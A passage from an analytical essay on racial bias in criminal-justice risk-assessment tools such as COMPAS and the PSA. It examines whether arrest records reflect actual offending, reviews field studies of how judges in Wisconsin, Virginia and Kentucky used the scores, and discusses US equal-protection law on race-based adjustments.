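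How often people buy drugs may explain part of the gap. *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use* reports that Black people made up 13 per cent of the past year's cannabis users, but made 24 per cent of the purchases and reported 23 per cent of the users' drug arrests. If every purchase is a separate chance of arrest, Black users were arrested about as often as their share of purchases would predict. The comparison is rough, because the arrests could involve any drug, while the purchases were only of cannabis. The finding also weakens the charge of police prejudice more than the case for correction, because someone who buys a little cannabis every few days is more likely to end up with a record than someone who buys a month's supply at once, but is no more dangerous.

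State law also affects how well drug arrests show who uses drugs. *Association of Racial Disparity of Cannabis Possession Arrests Among Adults and Youths* compares 43 states between 2008 and 2019. In the nine that legalised cannabis, possession arrests fell by 94 per cent among Black adults and 92 per cent among white adults. In the 26 that did not change their cannabis laws, the Black arrest rate rose from 4.0 to 4.5 times the white rate. Two people with the same habit can therefore have different records because they live in different states, and a risk tool will give the one with more arrests a higher score.

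### Violent crime

Victim surveys provide a check on arrest records for violent crime that does not depend on the police. In the National Crime Victimization Survey, researchers ask a sample of households about crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the racial make-up of the offenders victims describe roughly matches that of the people police arrest for the same kinds of violence. If police arrested Black people for violence far more readily than white people who did the same things, the racial make-up of the two groups should differ. But an overall match could still hide large differences between places or types of crime.

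Fogliato and colleagues looked for such differences in about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often police made an arrest:

| Offence | Black offender | White offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 67% | 73% |
| Rape | 25% | 27% |
| Robbery | 19% | 36% |
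| Aggravated assault | 44% | 62% |
| Simple assault | 43% | 57% |

For every type of offence, police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders. Much of the difference comes from where people live. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 per cent of simple assaults, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, they made an arrest in 54 per cent, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51 per cent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5 per cent of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

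Police may make fewer arrests in such places because they put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, Fogliato and colleagues suggest, or because residents distrust them after years of heavy policing and are less willing to help. Either would be an injustice, but it would also make arrest records understate violence there. If 100 people in each city commit an assault that comes to police attention, police will arrest about 26 of them in Memphis and 54 in Nashville. A tool trained on those arrests could rate the Memphis group as about half as dangerous as the Nashville group. Correcting this error would raise scores in Memphis, where most offenders are Black.

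Arrest records also distort comparisons between crimes. Police made an arrest in about a quarter of reported rapes, but in more than half of aggravated assaults. A tool that predicts violent arrests may therefore underestimate how dangerous sex offenders are compared with people who commit assaults.

These figures do not prove that police treat Black suspects leniently. When the researchers adjusted for the details of each crime, the differences between Black and white offenders were mostly small and reversed for some kinds of incident. For example, when the victim of a simple assault was Black, a white offender was less likely than a Black one to be arrested. Fogliato and colleagues also cite research by Lantz and Wenger, which found that when a Black person and a white person committed a crime together, police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black partner. Because the partners committed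 the same crime in the same place, this comparison is better evidence of how police treat individuals.

The incident data have other gaps. They do not distinguish rightful from wrongful arrests, some police forces may not have recorded incidents that led to no arrest, and most Hispanic people are recorded as white. Victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. There is evidence that crimes against Black victims are reported more often, which could explain why the victim survey matches arrests even though police make fewer arrests per reported crime.

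### Why later arrests cannot settle the question

Most studies of bias in risk tools check whether people with the same score are rearrested equally often, and do not use data from victims or surveys of offenders. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, ran this check on 34,794 Black and white people under federal supervision, whom probation officers had assessed with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. Black and white people with the same score were equally likely to be arrested again. Black people scored higher on average, by about a third of a standard deviation, and criminal history accounted for 66 per cent of that difference.

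This is good evidence that the tool predicts arrests without racial bias, but not that the arrests themselves are unbiased. If 15 per cent of the people with a certain score are rearrested in each of two groups, the tool passes the test. But if police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other, 30 per cent of people with that score reoffended in the first group and 60 per cent in the second. More elaborate tests have the same limit. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) found bias against Black people by some definitions of fairness and against white people by others, but used recorded recidivism to measure both.

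Skeem and Lowenkamp partly anticipated the problem and described arrests for violence as the least biased measure available. The victim survey supports that choice for national averages, but the figures from Memphis and Nashville show that the measure can still fail badly in a particular city.

They also reject Harcourt's claim that criminal history is a proxy for race, but they define "proxy" more narrowly than he does. By their definition, criminal history would be a proxy only if race alone predicted arrest as well as race and criminal history did together. For Harcourt's objection to hold, criminal history and race need only be strongly linked. Criminal history can predict arrest much better than race does and still carry the effects of unequal policing into the score.

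### A claim that race causes higher scores

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that race causes Black people to receive higher COMPAS scores. They used 60,789 scores from the data that ProPublica published, and compared Black people with everyone else by three methods:

- FACE ("fair on average causal effect") gives extra weight to people who are unusual in their group. If the Black people in the data are younger than the others, it counts older Black people more heavily until the groups are alike in age. The estimated difference was 0.19.
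- FACT ("fair on average causal effect on the treated") matches each Black person with a similar person from the other group and discards people without a match. Three versions gave 0.12, 0.16 and 0.18.
- A causal forest uses many decision trees to sort people into small sets with similar recorded facts, then compares scores within each set. It gave 0.12.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that Black people score 12 to 19 per cent higher than others with similar criminal histories, socioeconomic status, locations and other characteristics. But they do not state the unit of their results. If the results are in points on the COMPAS scale, where the average score in the data was 3.58, the difference is only about 3.5 to 5 per cent.

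It is also unclear in what sense race causes the gap in scores. COMPAS does not use race, so changing only a man's recorded race would not change his score. The three methods measure the gap that remains between people of different races who match on the recorded facts. That gap is an effect of race only if the researchers included everything else that affects the score and differs by race. Their list of variables includes sex, year of birth, marital status, language and custody status, but not criminal history, employment or income, although the article states that they controlled for criminal history and socioeconomic status. COMPAS draws on criminal history and problems with work, so differences in those may explain the gap. The list also includes a recommended level of supervision. If that recommendation depends on the score, matching people on it would hide part of the gap, so the estimate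 could be too low as well as too high.

Even a perfect estimate would not show that arrests misrepresent offending, because it concerns the scores, not anyone's behaviour. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's figure is similar to the racial gap of about 11 per cent that another study found in pretrial detention, and they call this similarity a strong indication of biased arrests. But a gap in scores is not the same as a gap in detention, and both could arise with or without biased arrests.

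Their other estimate concerns bias added by the software. Since the COMPAS formula is secret, they trained their own regression, a standard statistical formula, on the COMPAS data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the original scores, and 2.66 times as likely in the regression's predictions. By their measure, the gap grew by 20.58 per cent, from 0.518 to 0.625. They attribute 20.58 per cent of the final bias to the model and the rest to the data, but the increase is about 17 per cent of the final gap. More importantly, the original figures are COMPAS's own scores, so the comparison measures how the regression changed those scores, not how much bias COMPAS added to the arrest records.

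A model's predictions can exaggerate a gap in the arrest data. Suppose police rearrest 60 per cent of unemployed defendants and 40 per cent of employed ones. A program that must predict yes or no from employment alone, and aims to be right as often as possible, will predict rearrest for every unemployed defendant and no employed ones. A tool that reports the two percentages avoids this until a court applies a threshold.

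### Does fairness cost the accuracy that matters?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's most important argument is that fairer tools need not endanger the public. A tool changed to treat groups more equally may predict rearrest less well, but courts want to predict crime rather than arrests. If police arrest Black people too readily, the change may make the tool's predictions of crime more accurate. This argument holds only if the change is in the right direction and no larger than the distortion in the arrest data.

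The researchers tested two changes, running a separate ordinary model for each test. One change required equal shares of Black people and others to be rated low risk, and the other aimed for equal error rates. The table combines the results for 621 Black people and 623 others, using rearrest within two years as the outcome.

| Model | Rated high risk | Rated high risk, not rearrested | Rated low risk, rearrested | Correct predictions |
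|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, first test | 300 | 90 | 231 | 923 |
| Equal shares rated low risk | 23 | 3 | 421 | 820 |
| Ordinary model, second test | 431 | 141 | 151 | 952 |
| Aimed at equal error rates | 219 | 39 | 261 | 944 |

The model with equal shares produced them by rating almost everyone low risk, including 607 of the 621 Black people. It hardly forecasts anything, so it is not much evidence that a useful tool can be made fairer without making it less useful.

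The result for equal error rates is more encouraging, because the number of correct predictions barely changed. But the model wrongly rated 102 fewer people high risk and missed 110 more who were rearrested. It also rated only half as many people high risk, 219 in total. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detained people fixed when they estimated the downside of equal error rates, so this result does not contradict theirs. A fair comparison would use a single higher threshold for everyone that also put 219 people in the high-risk group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do not report that comparison.

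How much the additional missed rearrests matter depends on how many reflect real crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, but they concede in a footnote that there are no reliable data on who offends. A lack of evidence that the rates differ does not show that they are equal, and for violence the victim survey is evidence that they differ. They also cite research in which Black people did not commit more violence once the researchers controlled for neighbourhood crime, poverty and similar conditions. That is a good reason to reject race as an explanation of violence, but it does not show that arrests overstate the danger, because people who live in those conditions may be more likely to offend. If they are, changing the tool would have to be justified as compensation.

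Their evidence about policing is stronger. They cite a meta-analysis by Kochel and colleagues, which consistently found that police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. This is compatible with the low arrest rates in Memphis, because an officer may be quicker to arrest a Black suspect in front of him while his department solves fewer of the crimes in Black neighbourhoods. The size of the effect is less certain. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite Lantz and Wenger for an estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people for an offence, but Fogliato and colleagues describe the difference Lantz and Wenger found as slight.

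### Different answers for different offences

Drug arrests are a poor guide to who breaks drug laws, and an even poorer guide to who is dangerous. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai would not use them to predict recidivism at all, and the evidence supports their view. Differences in how people buy drugs may explain some officers' arrests without prejudice, but they do not make the arrests a better guide to who offends. Records of traffic offences may have similar problems, since police also find these offences largely by choosing whom to stop.

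The evidence on violent crime does not support a general reduction in Black defendants' risk scores. Victims' descriptions of offenders' race roughly match the racial makeup of arrests, and the incident data suggest that police may miss more Black offenders than white ones. Tool designers should worry more about differences between cities and between crimes. If Black defendants still score higher on a tool that predicts only violence, most of the gap probably reflects real differences in risk, so anyone who wants to lower their scores has to justify the change as compensation for historical injustice.

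Most tools predict any new arrest, whether for violence, drugs or theft. Arrest records give a very distorted picture of who commits drug offences, and none of these studies compares arrests with offending for theft, so a single correction for all three would be a guess.

Better data would come from following the same adults for several years after release, asking them in confidence what crimes they had committed, and comparing their answers with their arrest records. Fogliato and colleagues suggest combining police records with victim surveys and self-reports, but point out that existing self-report studies mostly follow young people in a few places.

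Researchers would also need to know how often each person offends. If each crime has an independent chance q of leading to an arrest, someone who commits n crimes has a 1 − (1 − q)^n chance of being arrested at least once. Suppose q is 10 per cent in one neighbourhood and 5 per cent in another. People who commit one crime are twice as likely to be arrested in the first neighbourhood, but for people who commit 50, the chances are 99 and 92 per cent. Unequal policing therefore distorts the scores of occasional offenders far more than those of frequent ones, so no single discount for a group can be right for both. People are also least likely to admit to serious violence, so researchers would have to rely more on victims' reports for those crimes.

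## What happens when courts use the scores

Better records would show whether a score is accurate, but even an accurate score affects a case only if the judge acts on it. American judges generally keep the final decision, and they may follow a tool for some defendants and ignore it for others. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a tool's error rates how many people go to jail because of it or how much crime it prevents. They have to study the courts that use it.

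### What the New York simulation promised

The best-known estimate of what these tools could achieve comes from a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and a different group of co-authors trained a program on bail cases from New York City and estimated what would have happened if it had decided whom to release. *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that the program could have cut crime (here mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time.

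These gains were possible because the judges were inconsistent. They released people with a 75 per cent risk almost as often as people with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not only the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offences and to treat low-risk people charged with serious ones as dangerous.

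To estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, the researchers compared judges who received cases at random, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull later did. If one judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and another releases 70, the behaviour of the extra 10 suggests what some of the defendants jailed by the stricter judge would have done. This method doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers tried several assumptions about them.

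The racial result is compatible with the Broward County estimates, in which narrowing the racial gap increased violent crime. Those estimates compared two consistent rules, while the New York simulation compared a consistent rule with real judges. If judges are inconsistent enough, a court can reduce both crime and racial disparity before it has to choose which to reduce.

The simulation's main weakness is that it removes the judge. It also tends to treat the release of a risky defendant as a mistake, although the judge may have had another aim, such as keeping a teenager out of jail. The researchers reduced this second problem by studying bail, where the law limits what judges may consider. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, still found that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes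 in predicting misconduct. Using the program where judges make such mistakes would improve their decisions. Whether it should replace every decision depends on how we weigh jail against misconduct.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The strongest evidence on a tool in use comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioners who hold first hearings there saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the outcomes over a two-year follow-up.

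Commissioners responded to the scores. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 per cent avoided cash bail when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58 per cent when the commissioner did not. Most of the others faced bail of $500 or less. But the scores had no detectable effect on new crimes, missed hearings, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness. New criminal activity occurred in 28 per cent of cases with the PSA and 27 per cent of cases without it.

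Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published interim figures for 1,891 cases. The researchers had the tool's recommendation for every case, including those in which the commissioner never saw it:

| | Commissioner did not see the PSA | Commissioner saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Commissioner required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
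| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |

The tool changed who had to pay bail more than how many people had to. With about 945 cases in each half of the trial, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 percentage points in the rate of new crimes, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. But it should have detected a fall of a quarter, like the one in the New York simulation, which would have taken the rate from 27 to about 20 per cent.

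Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of effect. People with high and low scores missed hearings at surprisingly similar rates, so the PSA may not have sorted defendants well in Dane County. Bail also seems to have made little difference. The researchers estimate that cash bail would stop only about 5 per cent of people from misbehaving, and that the rest would act the same either way. If that is right, even a perfect tool could have improved the outcome in only about one case in 20.

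The second explanation also matters for the dispute about lenient thresholds. The two-group example assumed that releasing anyone who would be rearrested adds a rearrest. If cash bail rarely prevents misconduct, a court could require it from fewer people at little risk to the public. That argument applies to defendants of every race. It is weaker for people whom a court keeps in jail, since they cannot commit crimes outside.

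### Would the tool have decided better alone?

The Dane County data also allow a comparison between the commissioners and the tool. When a commissioner requires cash bail, nobody can see how the person would have behaved without it. Randomisation partly solves this problem. Suppose that in each half of the trial, 800 of 1,000 people would behave well without bail. If the commissioner releases 620 of those 800 without bail in the first half and 600 in the second, the commissioner has needlessly required bail from 180 people in the first half and 200 in the second. Researchers don't know the true figure, but the difference would be 20 whatever it was. They can therefore measure whether the scores reduced mistakes without counting all the mistakes.

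The scores did not significantly reduce mistaken bail decisions. The trial never let the tool decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range of possible results for that case. Even so, the range showed that following every recommendation would have imposed more needless cash bail than the commissioners did, especially on people who were not white. For missed hearings, the commissioners' decisions were clearly preferable to the tool's if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as mistakenly releasing someone without bail. For new violent crime, the commissioners' decisions were preferable even if needless bail is only about a third as bad.

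The tool's harshness may come from Dane County's own table for turning scores into recommendations. With a milder table, the tool would have recommended bail less often from the same scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed, and it too recommended needless bail more often than the commissioners imposed it.

Dane County began giving the PSA to the court in all eligible cases before these results were available. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced the change in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. Since it took effect in January 2020, the county has had no randomly chosen group of cases without the scores for comparison.

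### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s Virginia added risk tools to its sentencing guidelines to keep low-risk non-violent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares non-violent offenders whose scores were just low enough for a recommendation against jail or prison with those whose scores were just too high. These offenders were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those who received it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter, even though judges followed the recommendation less than half the time.

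Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for Virginia's risk-assessment tool with others who were not, before and after the state adopted it. Their main sample had 64,675 convictions, according to their *Online Appendix* (2023). Judges gave high scorers longer sentences and low scorers shorter ones. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the tool brought no detectable reduction in the overall use of jail and prison, and no detectable gain in public safety, since reoffending did not fall.

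Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a seemingly more favourable study of more than 50,000 Virginia drug, fraud and larceny convictions. Low-risk offenders received much less jail time, though judges still appeared to discriminate against those who were Black. The two studies are compatible, because jail time can fall for low scorers and rise about as much for high scorers.

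Judges' leniency towards young people partly explains why reoffending did not fall. Offenders under 23 tend to have high scores, but judges often spared them anyway. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool:

| Change compared with other defendants | What happened | If judges had always followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Under-23s' chance of jail or prison | up 4 points | up 15 points |
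| Under-23s' sentence length | up about 12% | up by around half |
| Black defendants' chance of jail or prison | no detectable change | up about 4 points |
| Black defendants' sentence length | no detectable change | up about 8%, possibly by chance |

The figures comparing Black defendants with white defendants are less certain than those for the young. Stevenson and Doleac could not rule out that sentences for Black defendants had risen by as much as 12 per cent relative to those for white defendants. In 2019 they also found that racial gaps widened in the courts where the tool had most influence, but this finding deserves less weight because it does not appear in the summary of the 2024 version.

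The effect of always following the tool depends on which sentence the rule gives low-risk offenders. If every low-risk offender had avoided jail and prison, the use of incarceration would have fallen by about 19 percentage points. Under another simulated rule, which gave low-risk offenders facing prison a year in jail, it would have risen by about 5 points.

People who want courts to prevent as much crime as possible may see the leniency towards the young as a failure, while those who think youth reduces blame will see it as judges doing their job. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite the Virginia study as evidence that a single forecast is a poor guide when a sentence has several aims. The judges' treatment of unemployed offenders also resembles individual mitigation, since these offenders received sentences about 7 per cent shorter than those of employed offenders with the same score and recommended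 sentence.

But the same discretion worked against Black defendants. Their sentences were about 12 per cent longer than those of white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, even when Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants before the same judge. This difference does not prove bias, because the judges may have known relevant facts that the data left out.

The tool also predicted poorly. Its area under the curve was only 0.579, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex program that used more information, including race, and it reached only 0.591. The cases were all fairly similar, which makes forecasting harder, but the result suggests that a better formula would not have greatly changed sentencing in Virginia.

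Average sentences for sex offenders fell after Virginia adopted the tool, the opposite of what the state had wanted. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political cover, because a judge could point to the score if someone they released committed another crime.

### Bail reform in Kentucky

Kentucky offers better evidence that judges care about political cover. The state had used risk scores for decades, but in June 2011 a new law also recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. Just before the law passed, about 90 per cent of cases had such scores, yet judges released people without money bail in only 32 per cent of those cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* how the economist Alex Albright isolated the effect of the recommendation by comparing defendants with 13 points, who counted as moderate risk and received the recommendation,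 with those with 14, who counted as high risk and did not. After the law changed, release without money bail became 50 per cent more common for defendants just below the cutoff and did not change for those just above it.

Judges learned nothing new from the scores, so the recommendation itself must have changed their behaviour. Albright argues that it made releasing someone less risky for the judge. People can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. After 2011, judges could share the blame for a bad release with the legislature.

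Across the state, however, the law raised release rates much less than its text suggested. The rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 per cent, according to a summary of Stevenson's study by the American Constitution Society (2018). It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial increase had disappeared by the start of 2016, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

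Racial disparities grew after the change. Stevenson and Doleac attribute most of that growth to regional differences in how much judges used the tool. For example, suppose judges in two counties each release 60 per cent of defendants of every race. One county has 90 white defendants and 10 Black defendants, and the other has 50 of each. If judges in the first county start releasing 80 per cent of each group and judges in the second change nothing, the overall release rate rises to 73 per cent for white defendants but only 63 per cent for Black defendants, even though every judge treats the two groups alike.

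Albright also found that Kentucky judges were more likely to set cash bail against the tool's recommendation when a moderate-risk defendant was Black. Testing the tool alone would not have revealed this disparity, because it arose from how judges treated defendants with the same risk score.

### Other places that changed their bail systems

Judges can quickly return to old habits after a court adopts risk scores. Travis County, Texas, adopted risk assessment overnight, so *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) could compare cases just before and after the change. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5 per cent and detention fell by 8.5 per cent, but both effects disappeared within two months. Violent crime before trial did not increase, though there were some signs of more non-violent crime. According to *Judging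 Risk*, a federal judge found that judges in Harris County, also in Texas, rejected release recommendations as much as 66 per cent of the time.

New Jersey went further in 2017, when it adopted the PSA across the state and almost ended money bail. The number of people in jail before trial fell by more than 40 per cent between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, according to the state's courts. The jails held thousands fewer people, including many fewer Black people, but Black people made up 54 per cent of the jail population in both 2012 and 2018. Because several reforms happened together, these figures cannot show how much of the fall came from the risk scores.

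The same problem affects the evidence from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the PSA in 2014 but also trained its judges and changed its bail policies. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* summarises a study of more than 60,000 people, which found that money bail became less common with no increase in missed hearings or new crime. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research* reports that most studies find that counties release more people when they combine the PSA with other improvements, and find no link to wider racial gaps. Both organisations have supported the tool. Their summaries are good evidence that a county can release more people safely, but weaker evidence that it needs a risk score to do so.

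Reviews of multiple studies have found similar results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an analysis of 22 studies in which risk assessment was associated with less incarceration and slightly less reoffending. A difference of the size found for incarceration would lower a rate of 50 per cent to about 39 per cent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak. A separate review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools increased or reduced racial disparities, and it also found a shortage of good studies.

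### Why equal scores can lead to different decisions

Researchers can isolate a judge's reaction to a score more fully with fictional cases than in field studies, because they can change one fact and leave the rest alone. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave such cases to practising judges in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*. Adding a risk assessment widened the gap between the sentences of richer and poorer defendants. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the assessment may have brought negative stereotypes about poor people to mind.

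The judges in this experiment knew nobody would go to prison, so the size of the effect in a real court is uncertain. But the result adds to the problem of the burglar whose hard childhood lowered his blame and raised his risk. Even a score that gives poverty little or no weight might lead a judge to see a poor defendant's circumstances as a sign of danger instead of a reason for leniency.

Some judges improve on the tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared 62 bail judges with an algorithm and found a subset who made better decisions when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people when the case had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one predicted little. The sample is small, but the findings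 suggest that a county could teach judges when to override a score, and that requiring every judge to follow the tool would make some decisions worse.

Judges often overrode the tools, and in Virginia they relied on them less over time, so this evidence gives little support to the worry that judges will obey a computer without thinking. The more common danger is that judges follow the scores selectively, which can reduce a tool's benefits for some people while leaving its harms in place for others.

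### What would happen to a mitigating adjustment

None of these field studies tested a tool adjusted to compensate for past injustice, or a court that applied different thresholds by race. The best available guide is how judges reacted to ordinary recommendations. In Virginia, a recommendation against jail lowered a person's chance of going to jail by about 6 percentage points. So if an adjustment moved 100 people just across the cutoff for that recommendation, about 6 of them would avoid jail as a result.

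In the two-group example, the lenient threshold spared 333 members of group A from detention and led to 200 additional rearrests, assuming that the court always followed the tool. If judges used their discretion and the change in recommendation had only as much effect as in Virginia, it would spare about 20 people and lead to about 12 additional rearrests. These numbers are only an illustration, because the Virginia estimate concerns sentencing and people close to one cut-off. In Kentucky, the recommendation had a larger effect on bail decisions near the cut-off.

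Judges might also deliberately cancel an adjustment. If they learned that a designer had lowered the scores of Black defendants, they could find those scores less reassuring and set bail more often. The overrides in Kentucky show that some judges were already less willing to accept a lenient recommendation for Black defendants. Judges would also resist a correction that made the scores more accurate unless they believed the evidence for it.

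Changing the recommendation may work better than changing the score. In Kentucky, the legislature changed judges' behaviour without changing anyone's risk score. A county could do the same by recommending release for more people while still showing judges its most accurate score.

The Center for Justice Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* examined this choice using a hypothetical tool and the records of more than 175,000 New York City defendants. It concluded that a tool free of bias could still contribute to racial disparities, and that the tool's effect depended partly on the release policy used with it. Like the earlier New York study, this was a simulation, so it could not show how judges would respond.

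New Jersey's experience raises the question of whether a policy should reduce the difference between groups' detention rates or the ratio between them. Suppose a court detains 40 per cent of Black defendants and 20 per cent of white ones, and a new policy halves both rates. The difference falls from 20 percentage points to 10, but Black defendants are still twice as likely to be detained. For someone who mainly wants to prevent the harm of detention, this is a large improvement, because 20 fewer of every 100 Black defendants go to jail. Someone who objects to the racial pattern itself, as Eidelson does, may think the main problem remains.

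A county could test an adjustment using Dane County's method. Judges would see the ordinary recommendation in a random half of cases and the adjusted one in the other half, and researchers would compare jail days, missed hearings and new crimes, including who the victims were. The adjustment would not have to use race. For example, the county could test one form of compensation by scoring everyone as if they had a job.

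## What the law allows

A county that ran such a trial with a race-based adjustment would probably be sued before it had results. In the United States, a court takes much less legal risk by using a tool that ignores race, even if the tool repeats the effects of past injustice, than by using one that considers race to correct those effects.

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. When a government openly treats people differently by race, judges apply "strict scrutiny", a test that few policies pass. The government must show that its use of race serves a compelling interest, meaning an extremely important aim, and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it goes no further than the aim requires. When a rule does not mention race but harms one racial group more than another, anyone who challenges it under the clause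 must first prove that officials intended to discriminate.

The Supreme Court required proof of discriminatory intent in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a police recruitment test that Black applicants failed more often. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), it added that officials must have acted because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) applied the same rule to punishment. A study of Georgia murder cases had found that defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. The Court upheld Warren McCleskey's death sentence because he had not proved that anyone in his own case meant to discriminate.

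COMPAS's unequal false positive rates in Broward County do not violate the Constitution unless someone proves that officials intended them. If the county closed the gap by setting a higher risk-score threshold for Black defendants, that policy would have to pass strict scrutiny.

Whether a policy is legal does not settle whether it is right. *Race-Based Remedies in Criminal Law* (Meyn, 2021) describes the moral disagreement behind the legal rule on government use of race. On the "anticlassification" view, governments do wrong when they sort people by race, whatever their motive. On the "antisubordination" view, they do wrong when they keep a racial group in an inferior position, so they may use race to end that position. The Supreme Court has followed the anticlassification view. Someone can think antisubordination is a better account of equality and still advise a county against relying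 on it, because an adjustment helps nobody once a judge strikes it down.

### Why unequal effects are hard to challenge

A rule about intent is hard to apply to risk tools. *Beyond Intent*, a 2021 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that an algorithm has no intentions and that the judge who uses it did not choose its inputs. The developers chose them, but they can say that they wanted accurate forecasts. They also leave race out of the inputs, so a defendant cannot point to an explicit racial classification, even if the tool relies on facts closely linked to race.

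The note proposes borrowing from the law on juries. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), evidence that a group was under-represented on juries, together with a selection process that was open to abuse, was enough to require an explanation from the state. A defendant who showed that a risk tool had a very unequal effect, plus some further sign of unfairness, could likewise shift the burden to the state. This would give states a reason to understand the tools they use, but it might not change many results. The note concedes that governments easily find neutral explanations in jury cases, and a state with a risk tool could reply that its inputs predict rearrest.

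The proposal also relied on voting cases, in which courts had given more weight to unequal effects, but that comparison is now weaker. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a state's voting map violates section 2 of the Voting Rights Act only if the evidence strongly suggests intentional discrimination. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that challengers would find a racial motive nearly impossible to prove. *Callais* does not govern sentencing, but it makes the present Court less likely to relax the intent requirement for risk tools.

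Congress can pass laws that protect people more than the Constitution does. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination by bodies that take federal money, including many courts and police forces. Federal rules under Title VI long prohibited practices with an unjustified "disparate impact", meaning a worse effect on one group, whether or not anyone intended it. *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) barred private individuals from suing under those rules, so defendants depended on the federal government to enforce them.

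That hope has largely gone. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told federal agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact rules low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules under Title VI. The order removes federal pressure on counties to study or reduce the unequal effects of their tools, but it does not stop them from doing so, and it cannot change the Constitution or a statute. States can still offer more protection. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020, for example, allows defendants to challenge racial disparities in charges and sentences without proving that anyone intended them.

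### Using race to make forecasts more accurate

A designer who wants to add race to a tool to improve its forecasts has to satisfy strict scrutiny. Meyn cites the legal scholar Melissa Hamilton, who argued that a tool might pass if race made its predictions significantly better, but *Buck v. Davis* (2017) makes her argument hard to accept.

Duane Buck, a Black man, murdered his former girlfriend and another man in Texas in 1995. The jury could sentence him to death only if it thought he was likely to be violent in future. Howe recounts in *Opinion analysis* that Buck's own lawyer called a psychologist, Walter Quijano, who testified that being Black made Buck statistically more likely to commit violence. The jury sentenced him to death. A lower court later decided that two mentions of race had probably made little difference. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two, and Chief Justice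 Roberts wrote that "some toxins can be deadly in small doses".

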